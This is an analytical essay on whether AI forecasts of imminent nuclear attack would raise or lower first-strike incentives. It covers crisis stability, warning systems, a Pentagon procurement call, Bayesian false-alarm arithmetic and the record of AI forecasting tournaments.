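# AI forecasts of nuclear attack and the incentive to strike first

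## Nuclear warning, first strikes and crisis stability

States with nuclear weapons watch one another for signs of attack. Satellites and radars detect missiles in flight, and intelligence agencies look for preparations, such as submarines leaving port early or unusual orders on military networks. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to this work. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in 2025 that militaries increasingly use AI to analyze large volumes of data and understand what is happening around them. AI could also produce an attack forecast, which estimates the probability that an adversary will attack within a stated period. Leaders would receive this forecast before any launch.

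Suppose two nuclear powers are in the second week of a confrontation, and one president receives an AI forecast that puts the chance of a nuclear attack within 48 hours above 50 percent. No missile has been launched yet. The president could disperse the bombers, call the other capital, wait, or try to destroy the adversary's missiles in their silos. Whether the forecast makes nuclear war more or less likely depends partly on how good it is, and at least as much on what kinds of weapons the two sides own and how long each leader thinks there is left to decide.

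### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is a nuclear attack that a state makes before the other side has used nuclear weapons, usually against the other side's nuclear forces. It is called a pre-emptive strike when the attacker believes the other side is about to attack. In a preventive war, the attacker expects its rival to grow more dangerous over the years and would rather fight now. A 48-hour forecast of nuclear attack is relevant to the decision to pre-empt. It adds little to the case for preventive war, though it might serve as a pretext for one.

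The United States and Russia both keep open the option of a nuclear first strike. The United States has never adopted a policy of "no first use", and according to the Congressional Research Service, the president can order a first strike without anyone else's agreement, subject only to the laws of armed conflict. China has declared that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, according to SIPRI.

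In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) thought that a large US strike on Russian or Chinese nuclear forces would most likely do the United States more harm than any interest at stake could justify, because enough weapons would survive to hit back. They thought a strike was more plausible in a conflict with North Korea, whose force is smaller and less sophisticated. A president who learned that Pyongyang was preparing to fire might strike to limit the damage.

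These cases differ in their second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) pointed out that when each side can obliterate the other, the balance is stable only if each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. He illustrated this with an Old West gunfight in which either man could kill the other. Whoever drew first lived, so both had reason to draw. If each had been sure of living long enough to return fire with a steady aim, neither would have gained anything by drawing first.

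If an enemy can destroy a country's weapons on the ground, the enemy has a reason to strike first, and the country has a reason to fire the weapons before it loses them. Each government can also work out the other's reasoning, which strengthens its own incentive to strike first.

Schelling gave an example in which a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack if it is to threaten adequate retaliation, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country owns N missiles and the enemy fires k at each of them, then on average N × (1/2)^k survive. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire just over 200 to push the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the enemy must fire more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. The ratio the enemy needs therefore rises from about one to one, to two to one, to three to one, so on this arithmetic larger arsenals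 on both sides can be safer than small ones. Schelling thought the model much too simple to be a strong argument for arms races, but it illustrates why the weapons to count are those that would survive an attack. By the same reasoning, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive.

For US forces today, the pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them comes mainly from missiles in silos. According to Chambers and colleagues, submarines on patrol are very hard to find and can take evasive action, and bombers can fly to other bases if warning comes early enough. The missiles in silos cannot be moved, but the United States can see an attack on them coming and its command system can fire them within minutes. Even then, the pressure depends on how much the president needs those particular missiles. An attack on a few silos would leave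 hundreds of others, as well as the submarines. Only a massive attack with a good prospect of success would force the president to choose between launching the missiles and losing them, and Chambers and colleagues considered such an attack extremely unlikely.

Their confidence depends heavily on the submarines staying hidden. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if AI-enhanced surveillance could reliably locate submarines and mobile launchers, a state would have less trust in its ability to retaliate. He expected this to increase the incentive for pre-emptive strikes.

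Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by using nuclear weapons first. The more secure each side's second-strike forces are, the stronger it is. But the idea has always covered more than hardware. In 1961 Schelling described deterrence as more stable the less it could be upset by, among other things, "information and misinformation, accidents, alarms, and mischief". The historian Wilson (2019), who quotes that line in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, argues that Schelling modelled deterrence on the national economies he had studied as a young Keynesian, as a system that may or may not settle down after a shock. In Wilson's account, other strategists then applied the word "stability" to plans for protecting weapons that they had drawn up years before. If Wilson is right, assessing crisis stability requires asking how two governments would react to sudden bad news,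 such as a forecast of attack, as well as counting survivable missiles.

### Warning before a launch and warning after it

Strategic warning is evidence that an adversary is preparing an attack, and it comes hours to months ahead. Tactical warning is sensor evidence that the adversary has already launched its missiles.

Practitioners use these terms less consistently. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found "surprisingly little consensus" among US intelligence agencies about what they mean. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, defined strategic warning in a 2011 instruction as notice, from minutes to more than days beforehand, that hostilities may be imminent. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, objects that this definition combines two activities with different timescales.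 Detecting missiles is a matter of minutes, while judging from mostly non-technical signs that an attack is near is a matter of hours and days at the least. The confusion matters when a machine produces the warning, because a president told only that "warning" has arrived may not know whether anyone has detected a missile.

A detection is a report about something that exists, and officers can check it. In the United States, infrared satellites look for launches anywhere in the world, and ground radars track incoming missiles. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, the assessment draws on "two independent information sources using different physical principles" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Analysts then ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation, and a conference of officers reviews the result. People have caught errors this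 way, sometimes with less information, as when the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false satellite alarm in 1983.

A forecast of nuclear attack concerns a decision that the adversary may not have made yet and may still reverse. Radar cannot confirm that the adversary intends to attack. The outcome does not conclusively show whether the forecast was sound either. If it gave a 60 per cent chance of attack within 48 hours and no attack came, the estimate may still have been sound.

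For first strikes, the important difference between a forecast and a detected launch is timing. By the time satellites detect a launch, the missiles have left their silos, so it is too late to destroy them there. A forecast arrives while the missiles are still on the ground, which gives the president a chance to destroy them before the adversary fires them. It also gives the president time to do almost anything else. The strike threshold is the probability of attack above which a leader would rather strike than wait, and it depends on how much harm the leader expects from each choice.

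US planners use the term "pre-tactical warning" for something close to an attack forecast. Chambers and colleagues, who recommended improving it, meant signs that an adversary is about to do something that might call for a swift nuclear response. Analysts would learn what the other side's forces do on an ordinary day, then look for departures from it in the movement of weapons or in intercepted deliberations and orders. American analysts did this with Soviet forces throughout the Cold War, but Chambers and colleagues thought the skill had since declined. They conceded that officials might read too much into what they saw, but judged the danger manageable because the warning would prompt planning and discussion rather than an attack. That defence is reasonable as long as leaders limit themselves to planning and discussion, but they would be most tempted to go further in a crisis.

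### Launch on warning and the minutes available

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors and links that a state uses to warn of nuclear attack and to order and control its own weapons. The Congressional Research Service cites some estimates that the American version has about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems include the warning satellites and radars, a flying command post for the president, and aircraft that relay orders to submarines. An AI forecast of an attack might well come from outside NC3. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, but he thought its use in neighbouring intelligence and surveillance systems was almost certain. He expected it to influence nuclear decisions from there, perhaps without the decision-makers knowing.

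NC3 makes it possible to launch on warning, which means firing missiles on tactical warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. US officials tend to call this "launch under attack". The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, which is what submarines are for. The United States keeps the ability to launch on warning, but administrations of both parties have held that they do not rely on it. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed this in 2022. Launching on warning is retaliation if the enemy has already fired, but if the warning is false, it is a first strike by a government that believes it is retaliating.

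A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risk, gives two minutes for launching silo missiles in response and twelve for submarine missiles. Out of 30 minutes, that leaves at most 28 or 18 for officers to notice the attack, rule out a false alarm, reach the president and explain the options, and for the president to decide. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb all this and choose, the Congressional Research Service reports. A separate Nuclear Threat Initiative timeline allows two or three minutes at best. These are outside estimates,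 and they presumably differ because of different guesses about how long the checking would take.

Neighbouring states have even less time. SIPRI gives the example of India and Pakistan, whose closeness shortens missile flight times and raises the pressure to respond, though it adds that fear of fallout on their own territory may reduce that pressure.

Better sensors can add little warning time, because the missile's flight time limits it. Chambers and colleagues calculated that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. A forecast could come before launch, so flight time would not limit it. Forty-eight hours' notice would be nearly 300 times the ten minutes in the longer of the two estimates, enough for a president to sleep on the decision, consult allies and question the analysts about their evidence.

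A president would still be under time pressure in those hours. Chambers and colleagues treat windows of hours or a few days as "constrained" too. If a president is considering destroying enemy weapons before they are used, every hour of delay carries a risk that the enemy fires first, and evidence of the enemy's intentions will usually be far more ambiguous than a radar track.

### Two views of better warning

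Opinion on how AI would affect crisis stability falls broadly into two camps. One holds that better warning calms leaders and gives them more time. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that a system that spots patterns faster than people and analyses more of the data could give leaders longer to decide and to de-escalate, provided that it does not raise false alarms.

The other camp expects AI warnings to make leaders too certain and too hasty. The SIPRI researchers fear that military AI will shorten the time for decisions, and that a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect will make a leader more likely to act. Shanahan worries most that leaders will have false confidence in the information they receive, and doubts that anyone in a real crisis would have time to ask how AI had shaped it.

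## How AI systems turn intelligence into a forecast of attack

As far as the public knows, no state yet has a system that produces the attack forecasts both camps have in mind. But many of the parts exist or governments are trying to buy them, mostly for conventional intelligence and missile defence. How much a leader should trust the forecast depends on how the evidence is processed at each step.

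### From satellite image to briefing

Suppose an adversary's naval base usually has about six missile submarines at the pier, and one morning a satellite image shows only two. A warning system would combine that image with radar tracks, intercepted signals, reports of troop movements, and information from agents and diplomats. Much of this would come from the "staggering number" of networks and sensors outside NC3 that, according to Shanahan, feed or could feed into the nuclear enterprise.

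Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) wrote *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* for a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They suggest also gathering leaked documents, figures on health and famine, dating-app data that might show where soldiers are, and records of how particular leaders reason and react. The information about leaders is the most important for forecasting a nuclear attack and the hardest to get. Balakrishnan et al. concede that even excellent secret intelligence may not reveal what a leader intends. The adversary can also plant false evidence or hide real evidence.

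Next, software has to clean the data and fuse them, which means working out which records describe the same thing at the same time. It has to match the pier in the photograph to the port named in an intercepted message, and discard duplicates. Some duplicates are hard to spot. Suppose analysts start with odds of 1 to 100 on an attack, and think an empty pier is four times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. The odds rise to 4 to 100, a probability of just under 4 per cent. Then an agent reports that the fleet is preparing for war, which they also consider four times as likely if an attack is coming. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 100, or about 14 per cent. But if the agent simply saw the empty pier and drew a conclusion, the report adds no new evidence and the odds should stay at 4 to 100. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that such connections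 become harder to trace as a system combines more datasets.

A model then checks the data for anything unusual. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reports an example given in a briefing by General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. Software counts the cars in a car park near a competitor's site, calculates the average, and raises an alert when the count moves outside limits that people have set. Operators then point another sensor at the place. In the submarine example, if there are usually six in port, give or take about one (a standard deviation of one), a count of two is four standard deviations below normal and would trigger an alert under almost any sensible limit.

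An alert of this kind shows that something has changed, but not why. The navy may be starting an exercise, avoiding a storm, or sending its submarines to sea to protect its second-strike force from an attack it fears. If operators respond by studying one base more closely, they will find more oddities there whether or not an attack is coming, and a model that counts oddities will then rate the danger higher.

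Other models score a list of indicators. Analysts choose in advance which preparations to include, such as submarines leaving port or leaders moving to bunkers, and give each a weight, and the model adds up the points. Newer models can learn from past cases which indicators matter. That helps if analysts have been watching the wrong things, but a model trained on few cases may learn their accidental details and miss an attack that begins differently.

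To turn a score into a probability, developers need to know how often similar scores came before an attack in the past. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against thousands of days of rain, and Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that even cyclones are extensions of ordinary storms. No nuclear-armed state has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons, so there are no past cases to count. Developers have to use conventional wars, expert opinion or simulated crises instead, and the probability will depend heavily on which they choose.

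Finally, someone has to brief the president. The analyst may know that the system's figure of 62 per cent falls to 35 if it leaves out one intercepted message, but a briefer with three minutes may pass on only the 62. Balakrishnan and colleagues want analysts to compare a model's output with other data and never treat it as finished intelligence. They also hope that people can join the process later and check fewer of the steps, which would free staff for other work. These aims conflict to some extent, because if nobody looks at the satellite image until the end, there are fewer chances to point out that a storm was forecast for that morning.

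### Classifiers, indicator models and language models

In a report on AI and nuclear risk, the think tank CNAS (2025) lists classification models, predictive models and generative AI as separate military uses. The term "AI early warning" can cover all three, although they are used to answer different questions.

A classifier sorts objects that sensors have already detected. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software used an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile, so that operators would see fewer false tracks. Agahi adds that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, or recognise readings that suggest a broken sensor. Developers can train such systems on many real missile launches,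 and operators can check the results with a different sensor. These systems work on tactical warning, so they might help an officer dismiss a false alarm, but they do not forecast what an adversary will do tomorrow.

Indicator models are used for strategic warning, and how far ahead they forecast varies a good deal. Balakrishnan and colleagues found some that score a country's political instability as much as two years ahead. They were not sure how much these add, since few policymakers need a model to know that Denmark will probably be calmer than Niger. Other models forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, over weeks or months. The models with the shortest time frame estimate where troops will go or violence will break out, usually no more than a week ahead and in a small area such as the Taiwan Strait.

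A 48-hour forecast of nuclear attack would be closest to these short-range models. But the models mostly track forces that are already moving, while the president wants to know what another leader has decided. In April 2025 Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They thought models could track the conditions for a conflict, "the tinder and the kindling", but could not predict when someone would start one.

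They also cite two successes. Rhombus Power, a US company, reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a US military system called Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Neither was a nuclear system, and both predicted attacks that were easier to forecast than a nuclear one. The Taliban attacked often, so developers had plenty of past cases, and Russia spent months massing an army where satellites could see it. A nuclear attack might need much less visible preparation, because ballistic missiles on high alert do not have to be moved before launch. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads sit on such missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

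A language model can write an account of what the adversary may be planning. Balakrishnan and colleagues think this could help an analyst who is puzzled by an anomaly, because the model can suggest explanations the analyst had not considered. Peters (2026) argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how conflicts might escalate. He opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions.

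That is a reasonable use in peacetime planning, when nobody has to act on the result. In a crisis, people can easily mistake a scenario for evidence. Given the empty pier, a language model could write equally fluent accounts of an exercise, a storm, a defensive precaution and a first strike. The detail in the first-strike account would not make it any more likely to be true. The president's judgment would depend greatly on whether the briefer presented all four accounts.

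A single product could combine the three kinds of system. A classifier would identify the submarines in the image, an indicator model would score any that were missing, and a language model would write the summary. A reader might be unable to tell which sentences in the summary describe observed objects and which are guesses about a leader's intentions.

### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

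In September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for a product that would do much of this. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, asked for proposals in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. Companies had until 24 September to respond.

DIU complained that information about space and missile threats is scattered across many sources, and that existing tools struggle to separate objects flying close together. It wanted software to combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software should find patterns and "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts could not find alone, and attribute events to particular actors or weapons. DIU did not define "predictive threat behaviors", which could cover predicting where a missile will land or predicting that its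 owner is about to fire it.

The software must display new data, or make them available to a query, within five seconds of arrival, and DIU would prefer two. It must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal conditions and bursts of about five gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. DIU was probably thinking mainly of tracking and interception, because a few seconds matter a great deal when a missile is in the air but make no difference to a forecast that covers the next 48 hours. But it also asked for storage of several years of data, which an indicator model would need to learn what normal activity looks like.

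The results would go to front-line operators through easy-to-read displays, and to other software through direct connections that would "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst who has to act on it, to a person who supervises an automatic process and can step in, or into a process that runs by itself. DIU wanted one product to support all three, so whoever sets up the system would decide how much human checking to require.

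Some of DIU's requirements would help with the faults described above. The software must show its reasoning and record where its data came from, which would make it easier to discover that two reports share a source. Suppliers must provide documents that the government can use to evaluate their algorithms and training data. DIU was less clear about what the confidence score should measure. If the software is 90 per cent confident that an object is a missile, the chance of an attack is not necessarily 90 per cent, and an officer in a hurry could confuse the two. DIU also said it would favour companies that could test their models on synthetic data and simulations. This is a sensible response to the shortage of real attacks, but a real adversary may not behave as the designers of a simulation expect.

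DIU did not mention nuclear weapons in the call. In the Defense News report *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) treated the project as missile defence, where operators are short of interceptors and must quickly decide where to use them. Agahi discusses the project as an example of how AI might improve nuclear early warning, which is a possible use but not the purpose DIU gave.

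In practice, tracking conventional missiles overlaps with nuclear warning, because some missiles can carry either kind of warhead. Kristensen and Korda give the example of the Oreshnik, which Russia has fired at Ukraine with conventional warheads and has also deployed to Belarus. Software that tracks conventional missiles would track an Oreshnik too, and its alerts would interest the officers responsible for nuclear warning.

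The Defense Innovation Unit was asking for a prototype, so its call is evidence that the Pentagon wants such a system but doesn't show that anyone can build one. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give its maker a production contract without another competition.

### Earlier claims and larger plans

The Pentagon was making bold claims about AI warning five years earlier. According to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021), the third Global Information Dominance Experiment ran from 8 to 15 July 2021 and involved all 11 US combatant commands. In the scenario, a powerful competitor threatened supply routes such as the Panama Canal. The experiment did not test nuclear warning. VanHerck told reporters afterwards that AI had given "days of advanced warning".

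According to Defense One, VanHerck explained that the experiment used no new sensors. The satellites and radars were already collecting the data, but an analyst might never have looked at a particular image, whereas the software could flag it within minutes. On this account, most of the extra days came from reading existing evidence sooner, which is useful but involves little prediction. In remarks reposted as *US Military Global Information Dominance Experiments*, he said he could use the time to position forces, send messages and prepare options for the defence secretary or "even the president".

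Other accounts were more cautious. TWZ's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* reported that the tools "could someday" let commanders see days ahead. An official release carried by Air University described the series as "technology risk-reduction experiments", meaning trials that come before a working system. According to FedScoop's *Northern Command*, VanHerck warned that neither Northern Command nor NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command he also headed, had enough AI.

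Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a joint US and British project in three phases. They list a North Korean nuclear launch towards Seoul among the events that policymakers want warning of. In the first phase, the two governments would collect records of past crises in a common format that showed the prior conditions, the trigger and what followed. Most existing collections hold dozens or hundreds of cases at best, and the researchers would like tens of thousands. The second phase would give analysts a set of separate models, trained on different kinds of data, whose results they could compare. In the third, the governments would build one large simulation of how conflicts start and run it thousands of times.

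The order makes sense, because disagreement between separate models would at least alert analysts to a problem that might go unnoticed in one large model. The final phase is harder to defend as a source of nuclear forecasts. If 600 of 10,000 runs end in nuclear attack, the designers have learned only that attacks happen in 6 per cent of their simulations. If they made the adversary's leader too reckless, more runs will repeat the mistake. Data on tens of thousands of coups, riots and border wars would not correct it either, since none of those events required a leader to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

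### What nuclear-armed states are known to use

The United States publishes the most about its nuclear systems. Agahi notes that its early-warning network is already partly automatic and relies on human operators to interpret what it detects. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reported from an expert workshop that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Kristensen and Korda are equally sure that AI contributes to many NC3 systems, but they write that it is usually assumed to do supporting jobs such as predicting maintenance, training staff and routine monitoring, which they distinguish from advising leaders in a crisis. The two accounts are compatible because software can clean up a radar signal without forecasting anything.

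US commanders want to go further. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) quotes his testimony, in which he also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems. This suggests that much of the work lay ahead. Cotton promised that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and an attack forecast would be part of what informs the president.

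In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. This is only partly reassuring, because the Pentagon could acquire much of what it needs to forecast an attack through intelligence analysis, without ever making nuclear AI a priority.

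Kristensen and Korda report that China is still building its early-warning system. Drawing on a study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, Saalman describes reported work on warning satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and radars designed to detect stealth aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles. Officers at joint command posts would collect and analyse the data. Saalman expects AI to help them sift it faster and links AI to some Chinese radars and early-warning platforms. Her survey relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports because China publishes so little, and the systems described do not include a documented model that forecasts nuclear attack.

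Chinese specialists disagree about the effects much as Western ones do. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University whose authors thought that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about rivals they did not trust. But they also shared Shanahan's worry about AI that can find mobile missile launchers, and their concern was American AI tracking Chinese and Russian ones.

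Much less is public about Russia. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) thought it likely that Russia, China and the United States would all explore nuclear uses of AI in seeking an advantage over one another. Their prediction does not establish that Moscow has a forecasting system today. Moscow did have one in the 1980s, when the KGB used a computer model called VRYAN to score the danger of a Western nuclear attack.

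## How accurate a forecast of nuclear attack can be

Suppose a government today builds a better version of that model and runs it every week. It catches 95 per cent of real preparations for a nuclear attack and gives a false alarm in only 1 per cent of weeks when no attack is coming. If it raises an alarm, the probability that an attack is coming could be as low as 0.1 per cent, though many people would guess 95 or 99 per cent.

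### What an alarm means

The 95 per cent is the chance of an alarm if the adversary is preparing to attack, but the president needs to know the chance that the adversary is preparing to attack if there has been an alarm. To work that out, analysts also need the prior, which is the probability they gave to an attack before considering the latest evidence.

Bayes' rule combines these numbers. In words, add up all the alarms you would expect, true and false, and find what share of them are true. As a formula:

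P(attack | alarm) = [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack)] ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

The vertical bar means "given", and P(attack) is the prior.

Suppose the chance of an attack in any one week of a calm period is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 such weeks, or about 1,900 years, there would be about one week of real preparations, which the system would probably catch, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore raise the estimated probability of an attack about 95-fold, but only to about 1 in 1,000.

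If relations are worse and the prior is 1 in 1,000, an alarm means about a 9 per cent chance of attack. In a bad week of a serious crisis, analysts might start from 5 per cent, and an alarm would raise their estimate to 83 per cent.

| Chance of attack beforehand | After an alarm | After a week with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.1% | about 1 in 2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 9% | about 1 in 20,000 |
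| 5% | about 83% | about 0.3% |

So alarms mislead most when attack is rare, which is nearly all the time. It also follows that two advisers can trust the software equally and still disagree about an alarm. If one started from 1 in 1,000 and the other from 5 per cent, they will end up at 9 and 83 per cent, and no amount of argument about the software will bring them together. (Whether even 83 per cent would justify a strike depends on the leader's strike threshold.)

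If the prior is 5 per cent, the system will raise no alarm in about 94 weeks out of 100, and each time the chance of attack will fall to about 0.3 per cent (last column of the table). A president who fears an attack has a real reason to wait if a good system has found no sign of one. This seems to me the best argument for the view that better warning will calm leaders, but it works only if the system catches 95 per cent of preparations.

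If designers let the system raise an alarm on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer real preparations but give more false alarms. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that Chinese officials worry most about missing an attack, because they fear a sudden American strike that their early-warning systems would not detect, while US officials worry more about false alarms. The two governments could therefore use the same software but set it differently, so that an alarm would be much more likely to be real in one country than in the other. With a 5 per cent prior and a system that detects 95 per cent of real preparations, raising the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 per cent cuts the chance that an alarm is real from 83 to 50 per cent. Perfect detection with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise that chance only from 83 to 84 per cent.

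### Why nobody can measure the error rates

The figures of 95 and 1 per cent are invented, and nobody could replace them with real ones. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. Analysts who write a system's rules by hand do not know which signs to include, and a machine-learning system has no examples to learn from.

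Developers would need many cases to test whether a system catches 95 per cent of preparations for attack. Catching 20 out of 20 would not be enough, because a system that catches only 86 per cent would do the same about one time in 20.

The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate, at least for peacetime. About 4,000 weeks have passed since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, all without a nuclear attack, and a developer could run the software on records from some of them and count the alarms. But most of those weeks were calm, so the result may not hold in a crisis, which is when the president needs it. In a crisis, an adversary with no plan to attack may still behave in alarming ways. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a country readying its forces for a pre-emptive strike might look much like one preparing to launch under attack because it fears a strike itself.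 If the system gave false alarms in 20 per cent of crisis weeks, an alarm would raise the estimated chance of attack from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. Using the peacetime false-alarm rate would put it at 83 per cent.

It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. Suppose the system raises an alarm, the president telephones the other capital and puts the bombers on alert, and no attack comes. The adversary may never have meant to attack, or it may have given up when it lost the advantage of surprise. Unless someone opens the adversary's archives, the developers will probably record a false alarm. If the alarm was in fact correct, retraining the software on that record may teach it to ignore real signs of a planned attack.

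Old crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, are an especially poor test for language models, because the models were trained on text that describes how the crises ended. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, warns that tests on past events often leak the answer. It cites an experiment in which researchers asked models to pretend not to know an outcome and found a 52 per cent gap in the models' scores.

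The prior probability of an attack is no easier to measure. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1 in 1,000 in every week since 1949, the chance of getting through all 4,000 weeks without one would have been only about 2 per cent. At 1 in 10,000 it would have been 67 per cent, and at 1 in 100,000 it would have been 96 per cent. The absence of an attack is therefore some evidence against the highest weekly risk, but it hardly helps to choose between the other two, which would lead to odds of attack that differ tenfold after the same alarm. It is even weaker evidence about the risk during crises. If 20 of those weeks had each carried a 5 per cent risk, there would still have been a 36 per cent chance of no attack in any of them.

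Governments could ask experts for a prior instead, but then they have to decide which experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group that studies prediction, brought together 169 people to forecast nuclear war and other catastrophes. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events of all kinds. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

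### How well AI forecasts other events

Developers can check their forecasts against what happens when the events are more frequent than nuclear attacks. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks* (Vivdych, October 2026) describes a model that uses past data and weather to forecast which types of drone Russia will send, where and in what time window. Its developers had already tested it on real data. Russia attacks with drones so often that the Ukrainian army should soon find out whether the model works.

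Forecasts of where wars will break out are harder to judge. Political scientists have compared their models in open competition, for example in ViEWS, an early-warning project that tested forecasts of conflict in Africa. But Balakrishnan and colleagues found that developers of geopolitical models measure performance inconsistently, so different systems' scores often cannot be compared.

The clearest comparisons between AI and skilled people come from general forecasting tournaments. Metaculus has professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot have leaked to the bots. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of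 0.26 points per question. This is effectively a tie, because two equally skilled teams would differ by at least that much about 94 per cent of the time.

The bots have improved quickly. They trailed by 17.7 points in the first quarter of 2025, about when Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. The gap grew to 20 points the next quarter, then shrank to 1.25 by spring 2026. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

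A second set of results comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of the score depends on "dataset" questions, which software generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, interest rates and counts of armed clashes. The other half depends on "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and include more one-off political events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions.

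Good Judgment, which has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. ForecastBench therefore has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and the institute accepts that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

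A more serious problem with using these systems in a crisis is that their forecasts may depend on market prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites the ForecastBench team's finding that several language models simply copied the market forecast when it was in their instructions. One older model, GPT-4.5, gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, and found none that clearly beat the market price it had been given. Traders on a public market do not see intercepted orders or secret satellite images, so a system that forecasts an attack from such evidence would have to do without a well-informed price.

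### How far this skill carries over to nuclear attack

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still have to learn how its accuracy declines on other kinds of questions. Forecasting a nuclear attack is an extreme example of these.

Some forecasting skill should carry over from elections to nuclear crises. A good forecaster reads widely, notices when two reports have the same origin and does not swing from 10 to 90 per cent because of a rumour. AI systems that do this well for elections could probably also forecast the smaller events of a crisis, such as whether the adversary will call up reserves or recall its ambassador within a week. These events happen often enough that analysts could check the forecasts, and a leader would find them useful.

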